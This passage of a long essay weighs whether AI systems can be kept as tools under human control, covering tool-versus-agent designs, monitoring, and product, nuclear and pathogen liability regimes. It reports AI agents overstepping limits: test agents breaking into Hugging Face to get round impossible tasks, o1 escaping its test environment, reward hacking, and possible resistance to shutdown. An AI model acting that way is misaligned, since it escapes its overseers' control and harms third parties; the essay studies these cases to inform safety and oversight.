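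AI companies have since divided over the same problem. In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wrote that developers should build AI "for people; not to be a person". He saw no evidence that existing models were conscious, but he expected that companies could build models that seemed conscious within a few years, and he wanted them not to. His proposal resembles the duty Bryson places on builders. In the same month Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models had interests that mattered. In January 2026 Anthropic published a document describing how Claude should behave, in which it called the model's moral status deeply uncertain and also asked the model not to undermine human oversight. A company can therefore insist on being able to correct its models without being sure that people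 owe them nothing.

Prescott's objection about loss of control is that people who are convinced that AI systems are only tools may fail to recognise the early signs of one that is improving itself beyond human ability. That could happen, but it doesn't necessarily follow from the tool view. Reactor operators have no doubt that a reactor is a machine, and they watch it constantly. OpenAI's failure to act on the warnings of May and June 2026 also looks more like poor monitoring than a philosophical mistake. Treating AI systems as tools should not mean assuming that they will stay where their owners put them.

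### Is the choice between person and thing too narrow?

The philosopher David Gunkel, who rejects how the debate is framed, separates the question of whether robots can have rights from whether they should in a set of lecture slides (Gunkel, 2019). He places Bryson among those who think robots can have rights but should not, because she accepts that society could define robots as moral agents or as beings to whom people have duties, but thinks doing so is neither necessary nor desirable. According to a review of his book *Robot Rights* on an LSE blog, this position rests on the premise that people are obliged not to build things to which they would feel obligated.

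If Bryson's premise depends on what people feel, it is stricter than it first appears. People become attached to things that nobody designed to be lovable, such as old cars, so a rule against building anything that people might feel obligated to would prohibit many harmless products. The premise is more workable as a rule against building machines that have interests of their own or that their makers design to exploit affection.

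In a 2020 essay on robot rights in The MIT Press Reader, Gunkel discusses a European dispute over a proposal to give robots a form of legal personhood, which more than 250 scientists, engineers and other AI professionals opposed in a signed letter. He points out that both sides assumed everything must be either a person or property, a division he finds arbitrary and specific to certain cultures. Roman law roughly placed slaves between the two, as both person and thing, but Gunkel also objects to using slavery as a model for robots.

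In 2010, Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology now at the University of Vienna, proposed basing moral consideration on the relations people already have with other beings. The usual approach is to ask whether a being has some property, such as consciousness, and then decide what people owe it. Coeckelbergh objected that nobody can check for consciousness directly, even in other people. Many families eat pigs but would never eat their dog, and a list of mental properties doesn't explain why, since pigs are roughly as clever as dogs.

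This works better as a description of how people behave than as a guide to how they should. Relationships can leave out a being that deserves consideration, as they may with the pig, and can include a machine for bad reasons. Boden and colleagues foresaw that a manufacturer might claim that a much-loved robot toy had needs, then charge the family for meeting them. If moral status came from relationships alone, the companies with the most charming products would have considerable control over it.

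Gunkel is right, though, that the usual two categories leave things out, and Bryson and Kime don't keep to them strictly either. They write that an AI system that stores and passes on human culture deserves the respect people owe to libraries and works of art. A society can protect a library without thinking it has feelings, and could protect some machines similarly.

The dispute matters most to the risk of losing control when somebody has to switch a machine off. An engineer who thought this would be like killing might hesitate, and Bryson is right to want to prevent that. However, people can have duties to something and still restrain it. They owe a dog decent treatment, but they also put it on a lead and may kill it if it attacks a child. An intermediate status for robots would be dangerous only if it included a right not to be stopped.

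### Goals that nobody chose

The claim that people determine a robot's goals is harder to defend for machines that learn. Bryson anticipated part of this objection in 2010, when she wrote that people might determine a machine's goals only very indirectly, by specifying how it acquires its own intelligence. She thought that people remained responsible however indirect their influence was.

"Determine" can mean either to cause a result or to choose it. Someone who throws a die causes a number to come up but doesn't choose which. Similarly, a developer who trains a model starts the process that produces its goals, without necessarily choosing or even knowing what they will be. The researchers who trained an agent to collect a coin did not intend it to learn to go to a particular place, and OpenAI did not intend to reward cheating.

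The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this leaves a responsibility gap. He thought it was unfair to hold a manufacturer responsible for what a learning machine does if the manufacturer can't predict or control it, and that there may be nobody else to hold responsible. Bryson has a good reply, because the manufacturer chose to build and sell a machine it couldn't predict, and it can be held responsible for taking that risk with other people's safety even if it couldn't have foreseen the particular accident.

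This reply saves the claim about responsibility, but it doesn't help with control. Bryson also argued in 2010 that a robot could be frustrated only if somebody gave it goals it could not meet, and that even then it would not mind if its builders made it treat frustration as a planning puzzle. Whether or not OpenAI's agents minded their impossible tasks, they treated the obstacles as puzzles, and this led to the attack on Hugging Face. A machine that doesn't suffer when it fails may trouble its owner less, but it can still keep trying in ways the owner would have prohibited.

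Bryson's later remarks leave more room for this problem. In the Carnegie interview, she describes alignment as making sure systems do some combination of what their developers and users want. That would take no effort if people completely determined the systems' goals. In a 2016 reply to a reader of her blog, she wrote that she had never called Bostrom's reasoning about superintelligence logically unsound. She thought he was wrong to attach it to a future technology, since governments and corporations already behave as he describes.

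Her own example is human culture, which she compares with Bostrom's imaginary machine that turns the planet into paperclips. People are replacing most of the world's large wild animals with humans, pets and livestock, though nobody set out to do so. Culture is also made by people, and no one person can switch it off.

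## Can a system that plans and acts by itself be kept a tool?

AI developers can decide how much a system may do without asking, and they can make it a design requirement that the system remain a tool. The simplest way to meet that requirement is to build a system that plans actions but leaves a person to carry them out.

### Advice without action

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of superintelligent AI. The institute expected an advanced AI to be an agent that maximises some goal, and hoped to find a goal that would be safe to maximise. Karnofsky thought releasing such an agent would be more than 90% likely to end in disaster, even if a hundred well-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety.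 He proposed building a tool instead, like Google Maps, which plans routes better than he could and leaves the driver to decide whether to follow them.

Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool displays it along with its likely effects and the other options that scored well. A programmer who can separate the calculation from the execution can leave out the second step. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from such a program, because it has no goal that deceiving the user would advance.

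Some people had told him that programmers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that anyone that reckless would probably ignore a theory of safe goals too, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This answers the institute well, but it means the tool design protects people only if somebody can enforce it.

### The same journey as advice and as action

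Suppose someone is driving to an airport at half past eight in the morning, and a route planner ranks the routes by time alone. The back streets take 35 minutes, the motorway 38 and the ring road 41. The planner ranks the back streets first, even though they pass a school just as the children are arriving.

If a route planner only gives advice, a driver who remembers that the back streets pass a school can choose the motorway from the list, even though it takes three minutes longer. If the planner also controls the car, it takes the back streets unless a passenger knows about the school, notices the route and objects in time. The developer could add a penalty for passing schools, but would also have to anticipate other hazards, such as street markets and flooded underpasses.

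| | Route as advice | Route as action |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the destination? | The driver | The passenger |
| Who weighs what the planner leaves out? | The driver, on the day | The developer, in advance |
| Who notices trouble on the way? | The driver, who has to watch the road | The car, or a passenger who happens to be looking |
| What happens if the person does nothing? | The car stays where it is | The car carries on |

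The last row matters most for control. If the system only gives advice, the journey never starts when the person isn't paying attention, but if the system acts, the person's inattention lets a mistake continue.

A developer can try to combine the two by having the car propose each turn and wait for approval. This works for one car. But if a delivery company has 1,000 vans and recalculates each van's route every five minutes, there are 12,000 decisions an hour to approve. If a person needs ten seconds to check each one, the company needs 34 people checking full-time. It could hire them, recalculate less often, or let one person approve the routes without checking them.

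### Why people might not stay with tools

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky in 2012 that a program that only shows people plans is easy to describe in English but hard to code. The program has to work out what the user wants, predict what each plan would lead to, find a good plan without examining them all, and explain it. Explaining the plan may be the hardest part. A chess program can recommend moving a pawn, but its full reason is a tree of billions of possible moves. If a system recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein would cure a cancer, no doctor can confirm this by reading the sequence. A developer who rewards the system for how well things turn out for users may also get falsehoods that lead to good outcomes instead of true explanations.

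Yudkowsky thought an advisory system would need much of the same safety research as an agent, and that it was only one of many designs that people had thought obviously right. He did not conclude that agents were safer. Karnofsky's proposal is strongest when people can check the advice quickly. In Yudkowsky's examples, a driver can compare a suggested route with a map in seconds, and so has a real choice about whether to follow it. But checking the protein would take years of trials, and until then anyone who approved it would be acting on trust.

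In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued that people would abandon tool AIs because agents are more useful and better at learning.

The more familiar half of the argument is that systems that act by themselves are more useful. People would rather be driven to the airport than given excellent directions. Human checks also limit speed. If a person's approval takes half the time of each decision, removing every other delay can at most double the pace. High-frequency traders cannot accept that limit, so they leave people out, and people may then be too slow to step in. In 2012 faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. In chess tournaments where people could consult programs, the human partner was once valuable, but Branwen finds that from around 2007 human errors, including clicks on the wrong square,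 increasingly decided games.

The argument about learning is that a system that may act can learn more from less data, because choosing what to look at next is a kind of action. Suppose an engineer wants to know the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a glue fails. A system that can choose each test after seeing the last result starts at 500, then tries 250 or 750, and gets within one degree in ten tests. A system that has to use a fixed grid of temperatures needs about 1,000 tests. Branwen adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has learned when to refrain.

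The proviso covers most of what can go wrong. The example also supports only part of the conclusion, because a system can pick the next temperature without a bank account or a command line. And language models gained many of their abilities by predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action. But Branwen later concluded from this that GPT-3, an early language model, had learned to imitate agents just by predicting what people write. Developers now train such models further with rewards for completing tasks. The separation Karnofsky wanted still exists, but in the software around the model. The same model can answer questions in a chat window or run commands on a server, and a customer can switch from one to the other in an afternoon.

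Advice can also have effects that nobody approved. If a route planner sends thousands of drivers down the same back street, the street jams. Each driver chose freely, but the residents had no say. *Tools want to become agents* describes how advice could also lead to a tool acting by itself. If someone asks an AI for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the AI, which is unusually effective, so the best plan may be to let it act. The person can still refuse, but they would be rejecting the recommendation of an adviser they trust.

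### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler, whose imaginary bacteria had alarmed Joy, later became one of the main critics of the assumption that very capable AI must be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that a large collection of services, each with a limited job, could give people everything they want from advanced AI. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

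Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator would need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human psychology, but its task ends when the text is finished. It doesn't need more computers, or to still be running next week, to do that task well. Developers who reward quality and efficiency will select against any system that spends effort on something else. Drexler also separates the system that does a job from the systems that improve it. Other services, guided by people, would test a translation program, compare it with rivals and produce the next version, so the program would not rewrite itself.

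Drexler responds to the argument about competition by saying that speed matters much more in some decisions than in others. Missile defence and financial trading favour automatic control. A government choosing a long-term strategy has time to think, and a system that could make an excellent decision could equally well offer several excellent options. The strategy the government chooses can include fast responses. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

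This argument is persuasive for decisions that are already labelled as strategic, but many important choices are the sum of small ones. The delivery company in the earlier example decided to automate routing, and the system's 12,000 small decisions an hour added up to sending traffic past a school, which the company had never decided to do.

The attack on Hugging Face shows why all of the bounds matter. The agents' task was bounded, but their time and reach were much less so, and the limited goal did little to restrict how they pursued it.

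Drexler acknowledged in his report that the spread of capable services would make dangerous agents easier to build, and that companies might compete to offer services that are seductive rather than useful. In 2023 he added that language models had brought general-purpose agents closer than he had thought. He had expected specialised systems, but a single model could translate, write programs and answer medical questions. He still saw no good argument for preferring one powerful agent to a team of limited ones.

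### An AI that only explains

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, wants to remove agency at a deeper level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" trained to explain the world without trying to change it. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. Both parts account for uncertainty, so the system can report that two theories fit the evidence equally well instead of confidently picking one.

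Leaving out the commands to act would not be enough, since a prediction can influence what it predicts. A forecast that a candidate will lose may keep her supporters at home. The designers would therefore ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI does not exist or has no effect. They would also keep its training objective independent of what happens in the real world, so it could not score better by making events easier to predict.

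Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose three uses for it: helping human scientists, helping researchers design more capable AI safely, and acting as a guardrail on agents that companies build anyway. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit people had set.

The limit on each action's risk of harm has to account for how many actions the agent takes. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and an agent takes 1,000 actions that each carry that risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one action causes harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A guardrail that judges actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from several actions combined. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about phishing, where an attacker may ask a model for a persuasive email and nothing in the request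 shows whether it is for marketing or theft.

Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. In a non-technical overview for LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each a matter of degree: intelligence, the direction of effort towards goals, and affordances, meaning the ways a system can affect the world. A Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as possible and as little as possible of the other two. LawZero's formal safety case for the design deals mainly with "implicit agency", which is goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in a system's answers. It could be as mild as flattery or as serious as resisting shutdown.

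That is progress on whether such a system would be safe, but a safety case cannot show whether it could compete with agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues claim that more computing power would make a Scientist AI safer as well as more accurate, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to it. If this holds in practice, it would be a large advantage over present methods. But a customer who wants a flight booked will still need a system that can book it, and using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for that system would not remove the need for an agent.

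### How much autonomy is too much?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face ranked AI systems by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between branches that a programmer wrote, which functions to call, and whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They argued that the risks to people grow as people give up more control, and that at the highest level the risks outweigh the benefits.

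One of their precedents is a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the report against other warning systems and found it was wrong. A system with authority to respond by itself might have responded without that check.

This rule came too late to stop people from building programming agents that write and run their own code, which are now ordinary products. It is still useful for deciding where to run them. An agent that writes code inside a sealed copy of a project can do little damage. The same agent can do much more if it has the passwords to a company's live systems, and a developer may give it that access by editing one line of a settings file.

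### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor rely less on any special design. They think ordinary engineering, markets and regulation can keep people in charge of most kinds of AI. They call AI a normal technology, and they mean this as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so a normal technology can still be important. They leave out military AI and do not try to predict what comes after the advanced AI they describe.

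They base their prediction on the delay between inventing a method and putting it to use. Researchers may invent a method in a year, but companies then have to build products with it, customers have to change their habits and organisations have to restructure. Almost forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had made little difference to measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned whole buildings around the production line.

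Safety concerns slow adoption further. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, taught itself superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, where losing did no harm. Driverless cars took more than two decades because each round of learning took place on real roads. Tests can also mislead. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in development, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly been detecting cases that doctors already knew about.

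Popular figures can exaggerate adoption because they measure how many people use a technology, not how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking that they do it. They reject the idea that a person should approve every action, for much the same reason as Branwen. The person either becomes a rubber stamp or loses business to a less careful competitor. They disagree with him about what is left once approval has gone, and a driverless car shows the options they have in mind:

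- Auditing tests the car before release and at intervals afterwards, for example by replaying difficult journeys.
- Monitoring alerts a person when the car behaves unusually, so that nobody has to watch the ordinary miles.
- A fail-safe puts the car into a safe state when something breaks.
- Limited permissions confine it to streets and weather that it can handle.

These methods have long records in other industries, but each has to suit the situation. Pulling over was normally a sensible default for the Cruise car in San Francisco, but it was the wrong response when a woman was underneath the car.

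Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to reward good control, and they cite driverless cars, where the more careful Waymo has outlasted Cruise and Uber's car division. Their counterexample is social media, where harms are hard to trace to a particular product and competition has pushed companies away from good control. AI agents may resemble social media, because the harm they do can also be hard to trace. Although everyone knew whose driverless car had hit a pedestrian, Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible for its break-in when it disclosed it.

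### Two predictions that can fail

Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many areas people already perform about as well as possible, because the remaining error is due to chance. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading others to act against their own interest.

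A system from the British company Mantic finished eighth among several hundred entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament for people and programs. That does not refute the prediction, because seven entrants did better and most entrants competed as individuals, not in teams. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that by 2026 the best language models had overtaken the median member of the public but were about 20% behind superforecasters. If their progress continues at the same rate, they would match superforecasters around the middle of 2027.

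So the prediction has held so far, but by a shrinking margin. The next two years should help show whether people are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. If they are, the models' scores should flatten out near the superforecasters' level. Continued improvement well beyond that level would mean that the limit applied only to people.

Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. This looks like stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor than it is, because their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Changing one's mind in a debate requires no sacrifice, and people often donate to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already given that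 reason a year earlier, when they declined to count a test in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity.

Fraud is closer to what they meant. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent about 100 volunteers different kinds of phishing email. Messages that AI had researched and written without help had a 54% click rate, the same as messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The AI did not beat the experts, which fits the prediction, though the models were much weaker than today's. A decisive experiment would require trying to talk people into seriously harming themselves, which no ethics committee should allow, so the prediction may stand for a long time because nobody can test it properly.

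This prediction also leaves out a kind of persuasion that matters for control. Narayanan and Kapoor say that control would be much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. But an AI agent trying to get more access to a company's computers would not have to persuade an engineer to act against the engineer's own interest. It would only need to give a plausible reason to approve a request, and approving it would do the engineer no immediate harm. That is closer to winning a debate or raising a donation, where AI now has the advantage.

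### The critics, and what both sides accept

The best-known critics wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human ability. One of them, Scott Alexander, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI was already spreading quickly into consequential work, because professionals such as doctors had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to reorganise. More capable systems might need even less reorganisation. Factories had to be rebuilt for electric motors, but a system that could do a whole job might fit into a company much as a new employee does.

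This is a serious objection to the comparison with electricity, but it depends on systems having a capability that is in dispute. The Epic tool shows that a system can look ready for a job long before it is.

Another objection concerns Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people using AI. In chess, that stopped being true once programs no longer needed a human partner. They treat chess as an exception where speed decides the outcome, but predicting the shapes of proteins is harder to explain that way. Biologists had decades to work on the problem, and DeepMind's AlphaFold still did far better than any earlier method. People still decide how to use AlphaFold, so the example weakens the claim about ability more than the claim about control.

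*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, doubts that developers can choose to make tools at all. It argues that training a system to succeed at harder problems also makes it more persistent, whether or not anybody wants that. It mentions that OpenAI's o1 model once got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. The behaviour of the agents in July 2026 fits this pattern. Neither case shows that training for success must have this effect, because OpenAI had also been accidentally rewarding the wrong thing.

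In November 2025, members of both camps published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* about what they agree on. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do practically all mental work as well as people. They think such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They also agree that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not be making important decisions or running critical systems, and that governments need more insight into what AI companies are doing. Both camps think a secret, rapid acceleration of AI research inside a company would be bad.

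The remaining dispute is mostly about when strong AGI might come and how fast it would spread. It is easier to settle than it seemed, because evidence about the speed of adoption is now coming in.

### Is competition removing people from control?

Outside the AI industry, adoption looks fairly normal. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% over eight months. Large companies are moving faster with agents. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. In software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180% but new releases by only 30%, with no matching rise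 in downloads. These findings are what one would expect if the steps that follow an invention are the slow ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers better evidence of who is in control than adoption does, because it examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent proceed without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work nearly doubled within a few months, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

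Economic pressure is therefore reducing human approval of agents' actions, as Branwen predicted, and people are replacing some of it with monitoring, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Whether this is a loss of control depends on how well the monitoring works. A user who interrupts more often may be watching closely or may just be correcting more mistakes. Anthropic has an interest in the first, more reassuring interpretation, and programmers are better placed than most people to spot an agent's errors.

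The change is much faster inside the AI companies. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the exact figure is uncertain, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain so large a change. Narayanan and Kapoor pay least attention to these companies because they expect the risks to come mainly from deployment. Yet few of the obstacles they rely on to slow adoption exist there. The developer and the customer are the same company, the employees already know how to use the product, and no regulator has to approve each new use.

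Help Net Security reported in the same month that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. But people intervened because the agents got stuck, so their involvement is a weak guarantee of control. As the agents improve, companies will have less practical reason to keep someone watching, and will have to decide whether to pay for supervision that no longer speeds up the work.

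## Should the law treat AI as a product, a nuclear plant or a pathogen?

A company is more likely to pay for that supervision if the law makes it liable for harm or forbids it to run the system unsupervised. Legislators handle other dangerous things in different ways. A manufacturer can sell a kettle without permission but has to compensate people if a faulty one burns them. A power company needs a licence before it starts a reactor, and it also needs insurance. A laboratory needs approval to keep anthrax bacteria and further approval for some experiments.

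| | Product | Nuclear plant | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The manufacturer, or the importer if the manufacturer is abroad | The operator | The laboratory, its staff and sometimes its funder |
| When? | Safety rules apply before sale, liability after harm | Before construction and throughout operation | Before obtaining the organism, and before some experiments |
| Who pays for harm? | The manufacturer, as far as its money goes | The operator's insurer, then other operators, up to a cap | Nobody in particular, so often victims or taxpayers |

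### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) classes software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, as a product. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), an official summary, the directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same date to write it into national law, and some will be late. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, listed only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having passed the necessary laws by mid-August. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December.

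Several of the rules suit AI well. A developer that can still update a system stays responsible for defects that appear after the sale, including those that arise through machine learning. A manufacturer's liability for a defective product is not reduced if an attacker exploits a weakness in it. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulties in proving a defect may need to show only that one was likely, without explaining how the AI system works inside. National governments cannot cap the damages.

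Hugging Face still could not have claimed under the directive after OpenAI's agents broke in, because only human beings can claim. Even they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work, or for purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear any losses from its AI agent. If such an agent wasted someone's savings, the customer would have to rely on contract law or some other rule.

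A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. Most of the countries whose laws or drafts Covington compared keep this defence, but Finland's draft does not. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. But it should become harder to use as incidents accumulate. After July 2026, a developer could hardly claim that nobody knew agents might attack another company during a test.

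Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the result. The exemption protects volunteers, but if someone runs a freely published model at home and it harms a stranger, there may be no manufacturer to sue.

For robots, the EU's Machinery Regulation adds rules about control, which apply from 20 January 2027 and cover machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Manufacturers must make sure that such a machine stays within its defined task and space, and that people can correct it at any time. An independent body must check safety components that rely on machine learning. These rules would be useful for AI agents too, but an agent's space is much harder to define than the reach of a robot arm.

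Britain may follow the EU on liability. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, proposed in October to treat software and AI systems as products. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027.

### Is a chatbot a product in America?

American courts have not settled whether AI is a product. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled on a suit by Megan Garcia, whose teenage son had killed himself after long conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her ruling that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations.

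No higher court has reviewed this ruling. Conway refused to certify an early appeal in July 2025, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), and the parties later settled. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which advises companies on their defence, treats the question as open.

Other judges have disagreed about similar software. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a California case where the court held that social media platforms are not products, but the plaintiffs still won by proving negligence. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court is now coordinating twelve cases against OpenAI. In one of them, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired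 by Their Chatbots* (2026).

In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

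Conway's distinction would probably help people harmed by agents. A company can argue that a chatbot's remark is expression, which American law protects strongly, but it would struggle to argue that an agent was expressing something when it deleted a database.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Suppose a company's AI system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million a year. If the company has $20 billion in assets, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million a year.

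Now suppose monitoring would remove the risk for $50 million a year. Society would benefit, because monitoring would prevent $100 million of expected harm, but the company would spend $50 million to save itself only $20 million. If victims could trace the harm to the right company only half the time, the company would save just $10 million. Higher damages would not help, since the company already stands to lose everything it has.

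The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts deal with it by awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, the company ignores $80 million of expected harm a year. Suppose the same weakness has a 1-in-50 chance each year of causing a minor accident. A penalty of $4 billion for each minor accident, which the company could afford, would add 0.02 × $4 billion, or $80 million a year, to its expected costs.

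The proposal is clever, but a court would have to estimate how likely the disaster had been, and nobody can yet do that reliably for AI. A company facing a $4 billion penalty would also have a strong reason to hide minor accidents. The proposal therefore needs a duty to report incidents and a way to catch companies that don't.

Companies can run out of money long before a catastrophe. Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after it and Google settled several families' lawsuits. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company had assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each, and hoped to resolve the remaining legal claims through the bankruptcy. It was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing and staff, so legal claims were not its only financial problem. The chief executive blamed "significant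 legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Several states had also sued, and anyone with an unsettled claim now has to compete with the other creditors.

### The nuclear plant: permission first, then a shared bill

A reactor accident can also cost more than its operator owns, so governments regulate reactors directly instead of relying on the threat of a lawsuit. In the United States, a company has to convince the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that a reactor's design, site and staff are safe before operating it. The first licence lasts up to 40 years. The Commission keeps inspectors at each plant permanently and can order a shutdown.

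Most countries with nuclear power also make the operator alone liable for an accident, whether or not it was at fault. Victims don't have to find out whether the fault lay with the operator or the company that made a valve. The United States gets a similar result less directly. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 leaves most claims to state law, but operators give up their main defences if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an accident serious enough. The Commission decided that the accident at Three Mile Island did not meet that standard.

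The money comes in two layers:

1. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance.
2. If that runs out, every reactor operator in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of about $25 million.

With 95 reactors in the scheme, this comes to $0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion, or about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what further help to give. The insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

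The cap weakens the operator's incentive further. In a $100 billion accident, about 84% of the loss would fall outside the scheme. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the protection was worth about $600,000 per reactor per year, a small subsidy, though its value depends on how likely a very large accident is. A law without a cap does not necessarily compensate people better. Japan put no limit on what a nuclear operator owes, but Fukushima's owner was covered for only 120 billion yen. It has since paid victims more than 10 trillion yen, over 80 times as much, which it could do only because the government lent it the money.

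In this model, the licence therefore prevents accidents, and the insurance mostly makes sure that victims get some money quickly. But the second layer also gives operators a reason to care how others run their plants, because they would have to help pay for another operator's accident.

A similar pool for AI would give the leading companies a reason to check one another's safeguards. Six companies that each promised $5 billion could cover $30 billion of harm. Private insurers alone are unlikely to provide that much. They offer only $500 million for a nuclear site, even with decades of operating records. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard insurance contracts, introduced clauses that let American insurers exclude harm from generative AI. A government could make insurance compulsory, but it might then have to provide some of it.

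### The pathogen: a list and a locked door

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with links to white supremacists, ordered plague bacteria by mail. Owning the bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded with controls on transfers and tightened them after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001.

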